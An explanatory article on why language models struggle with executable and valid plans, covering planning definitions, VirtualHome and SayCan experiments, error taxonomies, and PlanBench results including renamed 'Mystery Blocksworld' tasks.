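# Why language models fail at spatial planning: executable plans, larger grids and the PlanBench tests

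## What makes a plan executable and what makes it valid

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, date the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted a wheeled robot to act on its own. For decades, plans came from search programs written for planning. With a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, a user can instead describe the situation in ordinary words and ask for the steps.

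The steps in a language model's plan usually read well, but they may tell a robot to lift a box that has another box on top of it, or to cross a room through a wall. A model that can find a route on a small map may also fail on a larger one. Such failures were common in models from 2022 to 2024, but later models have overcome many of them. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found one that solved more competition-style tasks than the leading search programs did. Describing precisely what failed and what improved requires a few definitions, most of which predate language models.

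### States, actions and goals

A state describes the world at one moment as a set of facts, such as "the door is locked" and "the person is inside." Any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action changes the state. It has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end, and it usually leaves most other facts unspecified.

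A plan is a sequence of actions. Textbooks often reserve the word for a sequence that works, but research on language models applies it to any proposed sequence, since much of the interest lies in the ones that fail. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the standard definitions in this wider form. A planning task has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state s₀, a set of goal states G and a transition function γ. For a state s and an action a, γ(s, a) is the state that results. Where the action is impossible, γ has no value. An action is applicable in s if γ(s, a) exists. Then:

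- A plan a₁, …, aₙ is executable if each action aᵢ is applicable in the state sᵢ₋₁ that its predecessors produce, where sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ).
- The plan is valid if it is executable and its last state sₙ belongs to G.

So every valid plan is executable, and plenty of executable plans are not valid.

In practice, people define γ by describing each action instead of writing out a table. Each description lists the action's preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. An action is applicable when the current state contains all its preconditions, and applying it adds and deletes the listed facts to give the new state. This scheme comes from STRIPS, the 1971 planner used by the robot Shakey.

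Classical planning, the simplest form, assumes that the planner knows the whole starting state, that each action has exactly one outcome and that nothing changes unless the planner acts. Even so, finding a plan is hard. Aiello and Georgievski give the example of a freight company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where "load this container on this truck at this place" alone has 45 million versions. In the worst case the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. Checking an existing plan is far easier, because it only requires going through the plan once and comparing each action's preconditions with the current state.

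### PDDL, planners and verifiers

Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which was created for the first International Planning Competition in 1998. A domain file lists the kinds of fact that can hold and the actions, with their preconditions and effects. A separate task file names the objects, the starting state and the goal, so one domain file can serve any number of tasks.

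A classical planner is a search program that takes these two files and looks for a plan. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes a well-known one, Fast Downward. It searches forward from the starting state, computing the states that applicable actions lead to and continuing from there, with a heuristic (a rough estimate of the distance to the goal) to guide the choice. Because the search only takes applicable actions, any plan it returns is executable. A language model writes its plan as text, and nothing in that process forces the next action to be applicable. Corrêa and colleagues describe the difference as two guarantees that language models lack: soundness (every plan returned is valid) and completeness (if a valid plan exists, the program finds one).

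An external verifier can supply the missing soundness. It checks a finished plan against the PDDL rules and rejects it if any step fails or the goal does not hold at the end. The usual verifier is VAL. Howey and Long (2003) explain in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* that it became possible once the third planning competition had settled what counted as a valid plan in the language. VAL also reports the first step that fails and its unmet preconditions, so it is useful for diagnosing errors as well as marking plans.

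### Three blocks on a table

Blocksworld is the standard small example, and PlanBench, a widely used planning test for language models, uses it for many of its tasks. In Blocksworld, a robot arm moves blocks one at a time. A block is "clear" if nothing stands on it and the arm is not holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; the arm is empty | The arm holds X |
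| Put down X | The arm holds X | X is on the table and clear; the arm is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The arm holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is no longer clear; the arm is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the arm is empty | The arm holds X; Y is clear |

At the start, block C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan is valid:

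1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

It is also as short as possible, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

Suppose a plan opens with "pick up A" instead. A is on the table and the arm is empty, so two of the three preconditions hold. The third, that A is clear, does not hold because C is on top of A. The plan therefore fails at its first step, regardless of the later steps.

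A plan can also fail in a subtler way, by achieving one part of the goal so that it blocks another. Suppose the plan is to unstack C, put it down, pick up A and stack A on B. Every step is applicable, and half of the goal now holds. But B still has to go onto C, and B is under A, so A has to come off again. Gerald Sussman described this problem in the 1970s, when many planners worked on one part of a goal at a time. Those planners ran into it whichever part they took first.

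### A walk around an obstacle

The same definitions apply to movement. For example, on a grid with three columns and two rows, a walker can move one cell up, down, left or right. A move is applicable if the next cell is inside the grid and free. The walker starts at (0,0), the goal is at (2,0), and an obstacle is between them at (1,0).

```
row 1    .    .    .
row 0    S    #    G
col      0    1    2
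```

"Right, right" cannot be executed because the first move runs into the obstacle. It sounds reasonable because the goal is two cells to the right, which is part of why reading a plan is a poor way to check it. "Up, right, right" is executable, passing through (0,1) and (1,1), but it stops at (2,1), one cell above the goal. "Up, right, right, down" is valid because it is executable and ends at the goal.

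### Why small error rates matter

Both examples are short, so a planner that gets nearly every step right will usually complete them without an error. Longer plans fail more often. If each step is applicable with probability p, independently of the others, an n-step plan is executable with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.99, that probability is 0.94 for six steps and about 0.61 for fifty. At 69 steps, the plan is more likely to fail than to be executable.

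In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of a faultless run drops to some level s. That length is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the per-step accuracy. With s at one half, a per-step accuracy of 0.9 gives about 7 steps, 0.99 gives 69 and 0.999 gives 693. A small gain in per-step accuracy can therefore multiply the length of plan a model can manage. By the same arithmetic, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, 2025), so a model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

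All this is best treated as a baseline. The assumption of independence is the first thing to give way. Imagine a hundred plans of fifty steps each, with 50 faulty steps among the 5,000. If the faults fall at random, about 61 of the plans escape them. If they all fall in the same ten plans, ninety escape, with exactly the same average accuracy per step. Clustering of this kind makes pⁿ too pessimistic. A valid plan of 1,729 steps that Corrêa and colleagues obtained from GPT-5, OpenAI's model of 2025, may be a case in point. Under the formula, an even chance of such a plan would require fewer than one error in about 2,500 steps. The plan came from a lift-scheduling domain, where the same few actions recur, and it seems likely that a model with the right pattern gets nearly all the steps right together. (It is a single plan, so it cannot tell us the model's error rate.)

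The formula can also be too optimistic, because accuracy may fall as a run goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named a word at each turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn but made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did on later turns, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect.

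Under pⁿ, a run fails at its first error, but an agent that can see the results of its actions may be able to correct the error. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of language-model agents working in browsers and desktop programs, and marked 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of them unaided, typically within two or three steps. Runs with errors succeeded 60.0% of the time when the agent recovered from all of them and 20.6% when it recovered from none. Some of that gap may be due to easier tasks, and results from browsers may not apply to mazes.

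In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a toy model to isolate the effect of repairing errors. At each step, a run without errors has a 0.03 chance of picking one up, and a run that already contains an error has a 0.05 chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about one run in ten survives a hundred steps. If each step also offers a 0.25 chance of repairing an existing error, about six in ten survive. A plan written in advance and carried out without checking the results gives no opportunity for repair, and some moves cannot be undone.

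### What a body and a place add

In embodied planning, a real or simulated body carries out the actions and limits which ones are possible. The arm in Blocksworld can hold only one block at a time, so "the arm is empty" is a precondition for picking one up. A robot with two grippers has to make several trips to carry five balls.

Spatial planning also requires keeping track of a position. A move such as "right" gives a direction but not a position, so the planner has to work out where the first three moves lead before writing the fourth. A mistake in working that out puts every later move in the wrong cell. Larger grids lead to longer paths, which require more of these updates, although length is only part of what makes path planning on grids difficult.

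The planner's view is also often incomplete. A robot sees only the room it is in, and in one set-up tested in *Can Large Language Models Be Good Path Planners?* (Aghzal, Plaku and Yao, 2023), the model received information only about its immediate surroundings. This breaks the classical assumption that the planner knows the whole state. It is then useful to distinguish actions that inspect the world from actions that change it, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues do. Whether a plan is executable depends on the actual world, not on what the planner believes about it. A walker who had never seen the obstacle at (1,0) could reason faultlessly to "right, right" and still walk into it. The walker would need to look first, because better reasoning about the old map would not help.

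### How researchers score plans

Executability is the share of plans in which every action is applicable, whether or not the plan reaches the goal. On grids, Aghzal and colleagues call it the feasible rate, the share of paths that stay inside the grid and avoid obstacles. Success rate is the share of tasks for which the model produces a valid plan. If a model produced the three grid plans above in three attempts, its executability would be 67% and its success rate 33%.

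When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used a plain prompt to ask Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, for complete plans, 45% were executable and 25% reached the goal. Executable plans that missed the goal were unusual in the study as a whole, though. Across its four models and six ways of prompting, 89% of the failed plans contained an inapplicable action. For grid paths that are executable but miss the goal, Aghzal and colleagues also record how many more moves are needed. The path "up, right, right" needs one more.

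Coverage, the usual measure in planning competitions, is the number of tasks for which a program finds a valid plan. Dividing it by the total number of tasks gives the success rate. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires a shortest one. A common compromise is to divide the length of the shortest valid plan by the length of the plan produced, so an eight-step solution to the three-block task, which can be solved in six, would score 6/8, or 0.75. Some tests also include tasks with no valid plan, where the correct answer is to say so. These need to be counted separately.

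Success rates from different studies are comparable only if an error has the same consequence in each study. In the interactive tests of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, one inapplicable action ends the attempt, because such an action might be dangerous on a real machine. Other environments reject the action and let the agent try again, so an agent that makes the same mistake can still succeed.

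## VirtualHome: household plans that read well but cannot be run

GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model from OpenAI, wrote a sensible seven-step plan for the task "brush teeth": walk to the bathroom, walk to the sink, turn on the water, grab the toothbrush, put toothpaste on it, put it in the mouth and brush. The plan cannot run in VirtualHome, a simulator of household life, because the simulator has no "brush" action and its taps respond to "switch on", not "turn on".

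Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, tested each model's plans in the simulator and also asked people whether the plans would work. The simulator could run 8% of GPT-3's plans, while people thought 78% would work.

### The simulated homes and the two scores

An agent in VirtualHome has 42 basic actions, such as "walk to", "grab", "open" and "switch on". Most actions need an object, and pairing them with objects gives 47,522 allowed steps. A plan for relaxing might be to walk to the living room, find the sofa, sit on it, turn to the television and watch. A fixed template converts each step into the simulator's notation.

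Huang and colleagues tested 88 tasks from a collection that crowd workers wrote, including "make bed", "pay bills" and "give milk to cat". The prompt contained one worked example (a task name with its steps in the allowed wording), followed by the name of the new task. The model continued the text without any extra training. It saw neither the list of allowed actions nor a description of the home, so it had to guess both.

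Executability was the share of plans that ran, averaged over all 88 tasks and seven homes. To run, a plan had to meet two requirements: each step had to match an allowed action on an object the simulator recognised, and each action's preconditions had to hold. For example, the agent could not take milk from a closed fridge. Formal definitions of an executable plan assume that the first requirement is met, because they cover only actions that exist.

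To measure correctness, ten people read each plan and answered yes or no to whether its steps would complete the task. This is weaker than checking that a plan is valid, because nobody compared the final state of the home with a goal. For a task like "entertain", that goal would be hard to define.

| Plans from | Executability | Judged correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, as written | 7.8% | 77.9% |
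| GPT-3 175B, after translation | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex 12B, as written | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex 12B, after translation | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| People | 100% | 70.1% |

Codex was OpenAI's code-writing model. The human plans scored lower on correctness than GPT-3's because the people writing them could only choose from the simulator's actions. For example, the human plan for "brush teeth" stops once the agent has picked up the toothpaste and the brush.

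Neither executability nor the judges' acceptance rate means much alone. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, an older and much weaker model than GPT-3, reached 39% executability, five times GPT-3's figure, largely by copying the example from the prompt regardless of the task. The judges accepted only 29% of its plans.

### How the translation step works

To raise executability, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's own wording with allowed actions, one step at a time:

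1. The program picks the worked example whose task name is closest in meaning to the new task. For "apply lotion" it picks "shave".
2. The language model writes the next step in free text, sometimes in several alternative versions.
3. A second, smaller model turns each version into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. It does the same for all 47,522 allowed steps.
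4. The program picks the allowed step with the highest score. For a free-text phrase â and an allowed step a, the score is C(â, a) + β·P(â). C is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, P is the average log probability that the language model gave to the words of â, and β is a weight, set to 0.3.
5. The allowed step goes into the prompt in place of the free text, and the model writes the next step from there. The plan ends when the best score falls below a threshold or when most of the model's versions are blank.

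The fifth step keeps the model's plan consistent with what the agent will do. If the program translated the whole plan only at the end, the model would base later steps on actions the agent never took. Without correction during planning, executability fell from 79% to 55% for Codex and from 73% to 40% for GPT-3.

The procedure doesn't check preconditions. It matches "grab milk" to "grab milk" whether the fridge is open or shut. So most of the improvement probably came from fixing the wording, and GPT-3's original 8% reflects vocabulary more than planning.

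### Why the judges liked the translated plans less

For "put on your shoes", GPT-3's own plan has the agent fetch the shoes, sit on a chair and put them on. The translated plan has four steps: find shoes, turn to shoes, point at shoes, wash shoes. Each is an allowed action, but the agent never puts the shoes on.

Huang and colleagues found two main causes for the drop in correctness. A phrase such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" combines several actions, so no single allowed step can express all of it. Plans also ended too early, often because the simulator lacked an action that the task needed. The translated plan for "wash dirty dishes" stops with the tap running and a plate in the agent's hand. On average, GPT-3's plans had 9.7 steps before translation and 7.4 after.

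The drop was 10 points for Codex and 12 for GPT-3. Its exact size is uncertain because there were only ten judges, and their averages had standard errors of 5 to 8 points. A stricter count included only plans that ran and that at least seven of the ten judges accepted. By that count, the human plans scored 66%, and the translated plans still scored far lower.

### SayCan: weighing what is useful against what is possible

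Translation guarantees that an action exists, but not that it will work at that moment. In the same year, Google researchers built SayCan, which added an estimate of whether the action would work. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of the system on a one-armed robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a fixed set of trained skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge".

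The language model (Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters) gives each description a probability of being the right next step, rather than writing steps freely. A separate model, trained on the robot's successes and failures, uses the camera image to estimate the chance that the robot would complete the skill if it tried now. SayCan multiplies the two numbers, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product. The program then adds that skill to the prompt and repeats the process until "done" scores highest. Multiplying makes sense if a skill helps only when it is the right one and the robot completes it.

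Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the sponge is out of sight. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Model's preference | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

If the robot followed the language model alone, it would reach for a sponge that is not there. The product is highest for "find a sponge", so the robot does that first. Once the sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.80, and that skill would be chosen next. "Use the vacuum cleaner" can never be chosen, because the robot has no such skill.

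Across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged that SayCan chose the right skills 84% of the time, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In a real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimates, the planning score in the mock kitchen was 67%. Ahn and colleagues also tried a method close to Huang and colleagues', in which the model wrote freely and the program picked the nearest skill, and its planning score was 74%.

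The success estimates helped most on eleven instructions where the right plan depended on the current situation, such as how far the robot had got in moving a can. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 36% for the nearest-skill version and 18% for the language model's preference alone. On plainly worded instructions such as "move the rice chips to the far counter", the nearest-skill version planned 100% correctly and SayCan 93%.

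SayCan estimates only whether the next skill will work, not whether the whole sequence will reach the goal. The language model caused 65% of the errors. On long tasks it mostly failed by stopping early, for instance after bringing one of two objects, which makes the plan executable but not valid. Later systems also report failed actions to the model so that it can replan, as Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) describe in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*.

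### Sorting the errors by type

A success rate gives no hint of what went wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, therefore had a program run each plan and classify its errors. They tested 18 models on 338 VirtualHome tasks, which took about nine steps on average, and on 100 tasks from BEHAVIOR, a household simulator whose tasks averaged about fifteen. Four of the error types matter most here:

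- **Missing step:** the plan never makes a precondition true. The agent reaches into a closed box, or tries to walk off while still sitting down.
- **Wrong order:** the necessary step is in the plan but comes too late.
- **Affordance error:** the object does not allow the action, as when a plan tries to open something that has no door or lid.
- **Hallucination:** the plan names an object or action that does not exist.

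In formal planning terms, the first three are all unmet preconditions. The table gives results, as percentages of plans, for four models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 70B.

| Model and simulator | Executable | Goal reached | Missing step | Wrong order | Affordance | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, VirtualHome | 81.3 | 71.5 | 15.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
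| GPT-4o, BEHAVIOR | 53.0 | 47.0 | 36.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, VirtualHome | 81.3 | 76.7 | 14.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BEHAVIOR | 69.0 | 60.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, VirtualHome | 66.6 | 59.0 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, BEHAVIOR | 42.0 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| o1-preview, VirtualHome | 72.5 | 65.2 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 11.5 |
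| o1-preview, BEHAVIOR | 91.0 | 81.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Missing steps were usually the biggest problem. On BEHAVIOR, 36 of the 47 GPT-4o plans that could not run failed because of missing steps. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, made only six missing-step errors on BEHAVIOR and no ordering errors. But it did worse than GPT-4o on VirtualHome, partly because 11.5% of its plans named things that did not exist. A further 6.6% were in a format that the program could not read.

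Li and colleagues attribute many of the missing steps to the way people talk. Someone describing a chore rarely mentions standing up or opening the cupboard, so a model that learns from such descriptions may leave those steps out too. The same habit affected how the models interpreted goals. For "serve a meal", every model put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate, presumably because people say "put the chicken on the table".

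The difference between GPT-4o's 81% on VirtualHome and the 8% that GPT-3 scored before translation reflects both a better model and much better information. GPT-4o received the starting state, a formal goal and the rules for the actions, while GPT-3 received a task name and one example.

### Household planning in 2026

Even newer models can struggle when they have to pick out the relevant facts for themselves. *TaskGround* (2026) gave models a request and a description of an entire home, and found that they were still unreliable when they wrote the actions directly. Its method identifies the relevant objects and works out what the task requires before any actions are written. With this method, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, matched or beat unaided GPT-5 in three of four comparisons.

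In a complete agent, physical execution may be a bigger obstacle than planning. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) sorted 301 failures of one household agent into planning, memory and physical execution. Execution was the hardest part, especially handling objects.

*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents Causal-Plan-Bench, which tests knowledge of preconditions more directly. The benchmark has 1,200 questions about videos of people and robots at work, many of them in kitchens. In one question, the step is to fill a mug at the sink and carry it to a frying pan, and the model has to identify how things must be arranged before the step begins. One wrong option describes the mug as already full, which is a result of the step rather than a precondition. Half of the questions are multiple choice with four options. For the rest, the model writes an answer,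 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol marks it out of 100.

The best general-purpose model in the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 43.0 overall. GPT-4o's results on the individual tasks are in parentheses. GPT-6 Astra identified the right spatial preconditions in 42% of cases (30%) and the right functional ones, such as whether an object can be opened or grasped, in 47% (39%). It scored 40.2 (36.2) for explaining how one step makes the next possible. It scored 39.8 (25.4) for finding and repairing the faulty step in a plan, the task closest to catching missing or misplaced steps. The benchmark does not count invented objects separately.

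These scores, including the one labelled "executability", are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, so they don't measure how often plans fail. Lu and colleagues also deliberately chose hard cases, and no robot or simulator carried out the answers. GPT-4o scored 35% on executability, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, although 81% of its VirtualHome plans ran when it was given a written description of the home's state.

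Lu and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the language of plans without tracking physical cause and effect. But in their own control test, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score fell from 37.0 to 20.1 without the video, so the model was clearly using it. The low scores could therefore come from misreading the video as much as from not knowing what an action requires.

Lu and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a million examples produced by the same process as the test questions. It scored 45.3 on Causal-Plan-Bench, slightly above GPT-6 Astra. Some of that lead probably comes from training on this kind of question, since GPT-6 Astra averaged higher on three outside benchmarks, at 60.8 against 57.4. Human experts scored 87.0 on Causal-Plan-Bench, but they came from the team that helped design it.

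## PlanBench: stacking blocks under familiar and scrambled names

GPT-3 scored low in VirtualHome in large part because it had to guess which actions the simulator allowed. PlanBench removes that difficulty by stating every action in the prompt, with its preconditions and effects. A program then checks whether the plan works. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) built *PlanBench* partly because, on common-sense chores, it is hard to tell whether a model has worked out a plan or remembered one.

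### How PlanBench makes and marks a task

The group, based at Arizona State University, automated the whole process:

1. A PDDL domain file defines the actions, and a generator produces random starting states and goals.
2. The classical planner Fast Downward solves the tasks. Its plans serve as worked examples and as reference answers.
3. Templates turn the PDDL into English, with one fixed sentence for each kind of fact and action.
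4. The prompt gives the rules, usually one solved task, and then a new task.
5. A program converts the model's answer back into PDDL, and the verifier VAL runs it. An answer that the program cannot read counts as wrong.

In one sample task, a yellow block is on an orange one, a red block is on a blue one, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 moved yellow to the table, needlessly moved red there too, and then stacked orange on red. The plan took six steps instead of four, but it counts as correct because it is valid.

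The Blocksworld set has 600 tasks with three to five blocks, and their shortest plans range from 2 to 16 steps. A second domain, Logistics, involves moving packages by truck within cities and by plane between them. PlanBench has about 26,250 prompts, counting every task type and the versions with scrambled names.

PlanBench has eight types of task. The table shows the percentage of Blocksworld tasks that two OpenAI models got right in the original tests. InstructGPT-3 is a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

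| Task type | Example | InstructGPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Blue is on orange. Get orange onto blue. | 7 | 34 |
| Optimal planning | Each action takes a minute. Do the same in the least time. | 6 | 33 |
| Verification | Does this plan work? If not, name the first faulty step and a precondition it lacks. | 12 | 59 |
| Predicting results | Blue comes off orange and goes on the table. Which facts now hold? | 1 | 32 |
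| Goal rewording | The worked example's task again, with the goal's facts in another order. | 61–78 | 58–87 |
| Plan reuse | The first few steps of the worked example's plan are enough for the new goal. | 17 | 65 |
| Replanning | Midway through the plan, the block in the hand ends up on another block. Carry on from there. | 7 | 48 |
| Generalisation | The example builds a tower by adding one clear block at a time. Build a taller one. | 10 | 28 |

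Scores for goal rewording are given as a range because the test came in three versions. In all three, a model can score well by copying the plan from the worked example, since that plan is still correct. InstructGPT-3 did as well as GPT-4 when only the order of the facts changed, although GPT-4 solved five times as many new tasks.

The scores for predicting results are more informative about planning, because a model that loses track of the state after a few actions can't reliably tell whether the next one can be executed. In this test, the model receives a starting state and a sequence of actions guaranteed to be executable, and it only has to report the final state. GPT-4 was correct 32% of the time.

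### The same tasks in scrambled words

Names carry hints. A model that has read a great deal about stacking things may know to clear a block before lifting it, whether or not it is following the stated preconditions. To find out how much models depend on such hints, PlanBench includes obfuscated tasks, which have different names but the same logic. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack":

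| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up X | Attack X |
| Preconditions | X is clear; X is on the table; the hand is empty | Province X; Planet X; Harmony |
| Becomes true | The hand holds X | Pain X |
| Becomes false | All three preconditions | All three preconditions |

In the scrambled version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The standard three-block task starts with C on A, and the goal is A on B on C. With the new names, the solution is: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B. A more extreme version replaces the names with random strings, so "unstack" might be "wio5amhq7814n006".

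Renaming does not affect a classical planner, because it uses names only as labels. To decide whether an action is applicable, the planner checks whether the labels listed as preconditions appear in the current state. Let γ(s, a) be the state that results from taking action a in state s, and let f be the function that swaps each old name for its new one. Then γ(f(s), f(a)) = f(γ(s, a)), so acting in the renamed world gives the same result as acting in the original and renaming afterwards. The two versions therefore have the same states, actions and valid plans, apart from the names. Fast Downward solved all 600 tasks in every version, in about a quarter of a second each. Drew McDermott, one of PDDL's creators, introduced obfuscated domains to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners did not rely on knowledge of particular domains.

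### Scores from GPT-3 to o1-preview

The first results came from an early version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3, InstructGPT-3 and the open model BLOOM on plain Blocksworld. About 3% of the models' plans were valid. Neither OpenAI model solved any five-block task, and none of their correct plans had more than eight steps. By comparison, 39 of the 50 people who each received a Blocksworld task wrote a valid plan.

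In the final version of the study, GPT-4 solved an average of about 12% of tasks. With a worked example, it solved about 34% of the plain Blocksworld tasks and 14% of the Logistics tasks, so the lower average must include the scrambled tasks. The table shows the percentage of 600 tasks each model solved on the three versions of Blocksworld.

| Model | Worked example | Plain names | Misleading words | Random strings |
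|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| InstructGPT-3 | Yes | 6.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 34.3 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | No | 34.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | No | 62.6 | 0.8 | – |
| o1-preview (2024) | No | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |

Valmeekam and colleagues re-marked GPT-4's plain Blocksworld plans under looser rules to see what was wrong with them. The loosest version ignored all preconditions and let no action make a fact false, so a plan passed if every part of the goal was true at the start or became true at some point. About 39% of the plans still failed. Each of these lacked an action needed to achieve some part of the goal, and many also contained actions whose preconditions were not met.

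By the summer of 2024, the best ordinary language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6% of the plain tasks. No ordinary model had reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld with the standard prompts. In September, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview, which Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* within a week of its release. The model solved 587 of the 600 plain tasks and more than half of the Mystery tasks.

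They also gave it 110 larger tasks, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. It solved 23.6% of them, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. Its success rate fell much more than plan length alone would explain if errors were independent. Suppose a typical task in the original set takes eight steps. A 97.8% success rate implies that each step is right about 99.7% of the time, and at that rate roughly nine in ten 30-step plans should work. So the individual steps must have become less reliable. More blocks mean more chances for one part of the goal to interfere with another. The larger tasks were also written in PDDL instead of English, a change that had roughly halved GPT-4's score on plain Blocksworld. And o1-preview's reasoning seemed to stop getting longer past a certain point.

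One of its answers to a six-block task shows how small the fault can be. The blocks start in a single tower, with A at the bottom, then C, E, F, B and D. The goal is a tower with E at the bottom, then F, A, C, B and D. The plan has 22 steps:

1. It moves D to the table.
2. It lifts B off F.
3. It stacks B on C.

The last of these, the plan's fourth action, is impossible because E is still on C. If the model had put B on the table instead and skipped the next two actions, which put D on B, the rest of the plan would have worked as written.

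Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 tasks with no solution by adding a contradictory fact to the goal, such as C on D when D also had to be on C. Earlier models had almost never identified such tasks as impossible. o1-preview identified 27, gave an empty answer to 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. Its explanations of these plans sometimes relied on a loose reading of the rules, such as counting A as being on C because A was on B and B was on C. With random names, it identified only 16% of the impossible tasks and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

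o1-preview was also expensive, at $42.12 per hundred tasks compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward ran on a personal computer at almost no cost.

### The argument that models retrieve plans

Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona group, explains the early results in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), where he argues that language models do "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what was stored in it, a language model builds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text. It can therefore produce new combinations, but with no guarantee that they are correct. On this view, a model that writes a good plan has pieced it together from similar plans without working out what each action does.

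Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Position* that a language model cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own, because hard planning problems need more computation than easy ones and the model uses the same amount on each word however hard the problem is. This is persuasive only if the model answers straight away. A model that writes out its working can use more words on a harder problem, and reasoning models are trained to do that. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply and said that step-by-step prompting changes the original question, but the model still does the extra work itself.

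The argument also accounts for other researchers' more optimistic findings. Kambhampati distinguishes knowing about planning (which actions exist, what usually comes first) from assembling an executable plan whose steps do not interfere with one another. Someone who asks for a wedding plan mostly wants the general knowledge and will rarely run the answer through a verifier. In Blocksworld, most of the problem is assembling an executable plan, since stacking one block too early can bury another.

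A correct answer doesn't show whether a model worked out the plan or remembered it. Kambhampati compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have tested reasoning the first time someone asked it but now mostly shows whether the candidate has seen a list of interview questions. Improvement after extra training doesn't show it either. GPT-3 solved 20% of the test set after training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld tasks, but Kambhampati attributes any such gain to better memory. The theory that models rely on remembered plans is therefore hard to refute from scores alone. The renaming test is important because the theory clearly predicts that changing the names will hurt performance badly.

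### What the drop under renaming shows

Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 plain tasks but only one Mystery task. A procedure that used only the stated rules would have scored the same on both sets, so GPT-4's success on the plain tasks depended on the familiar words.

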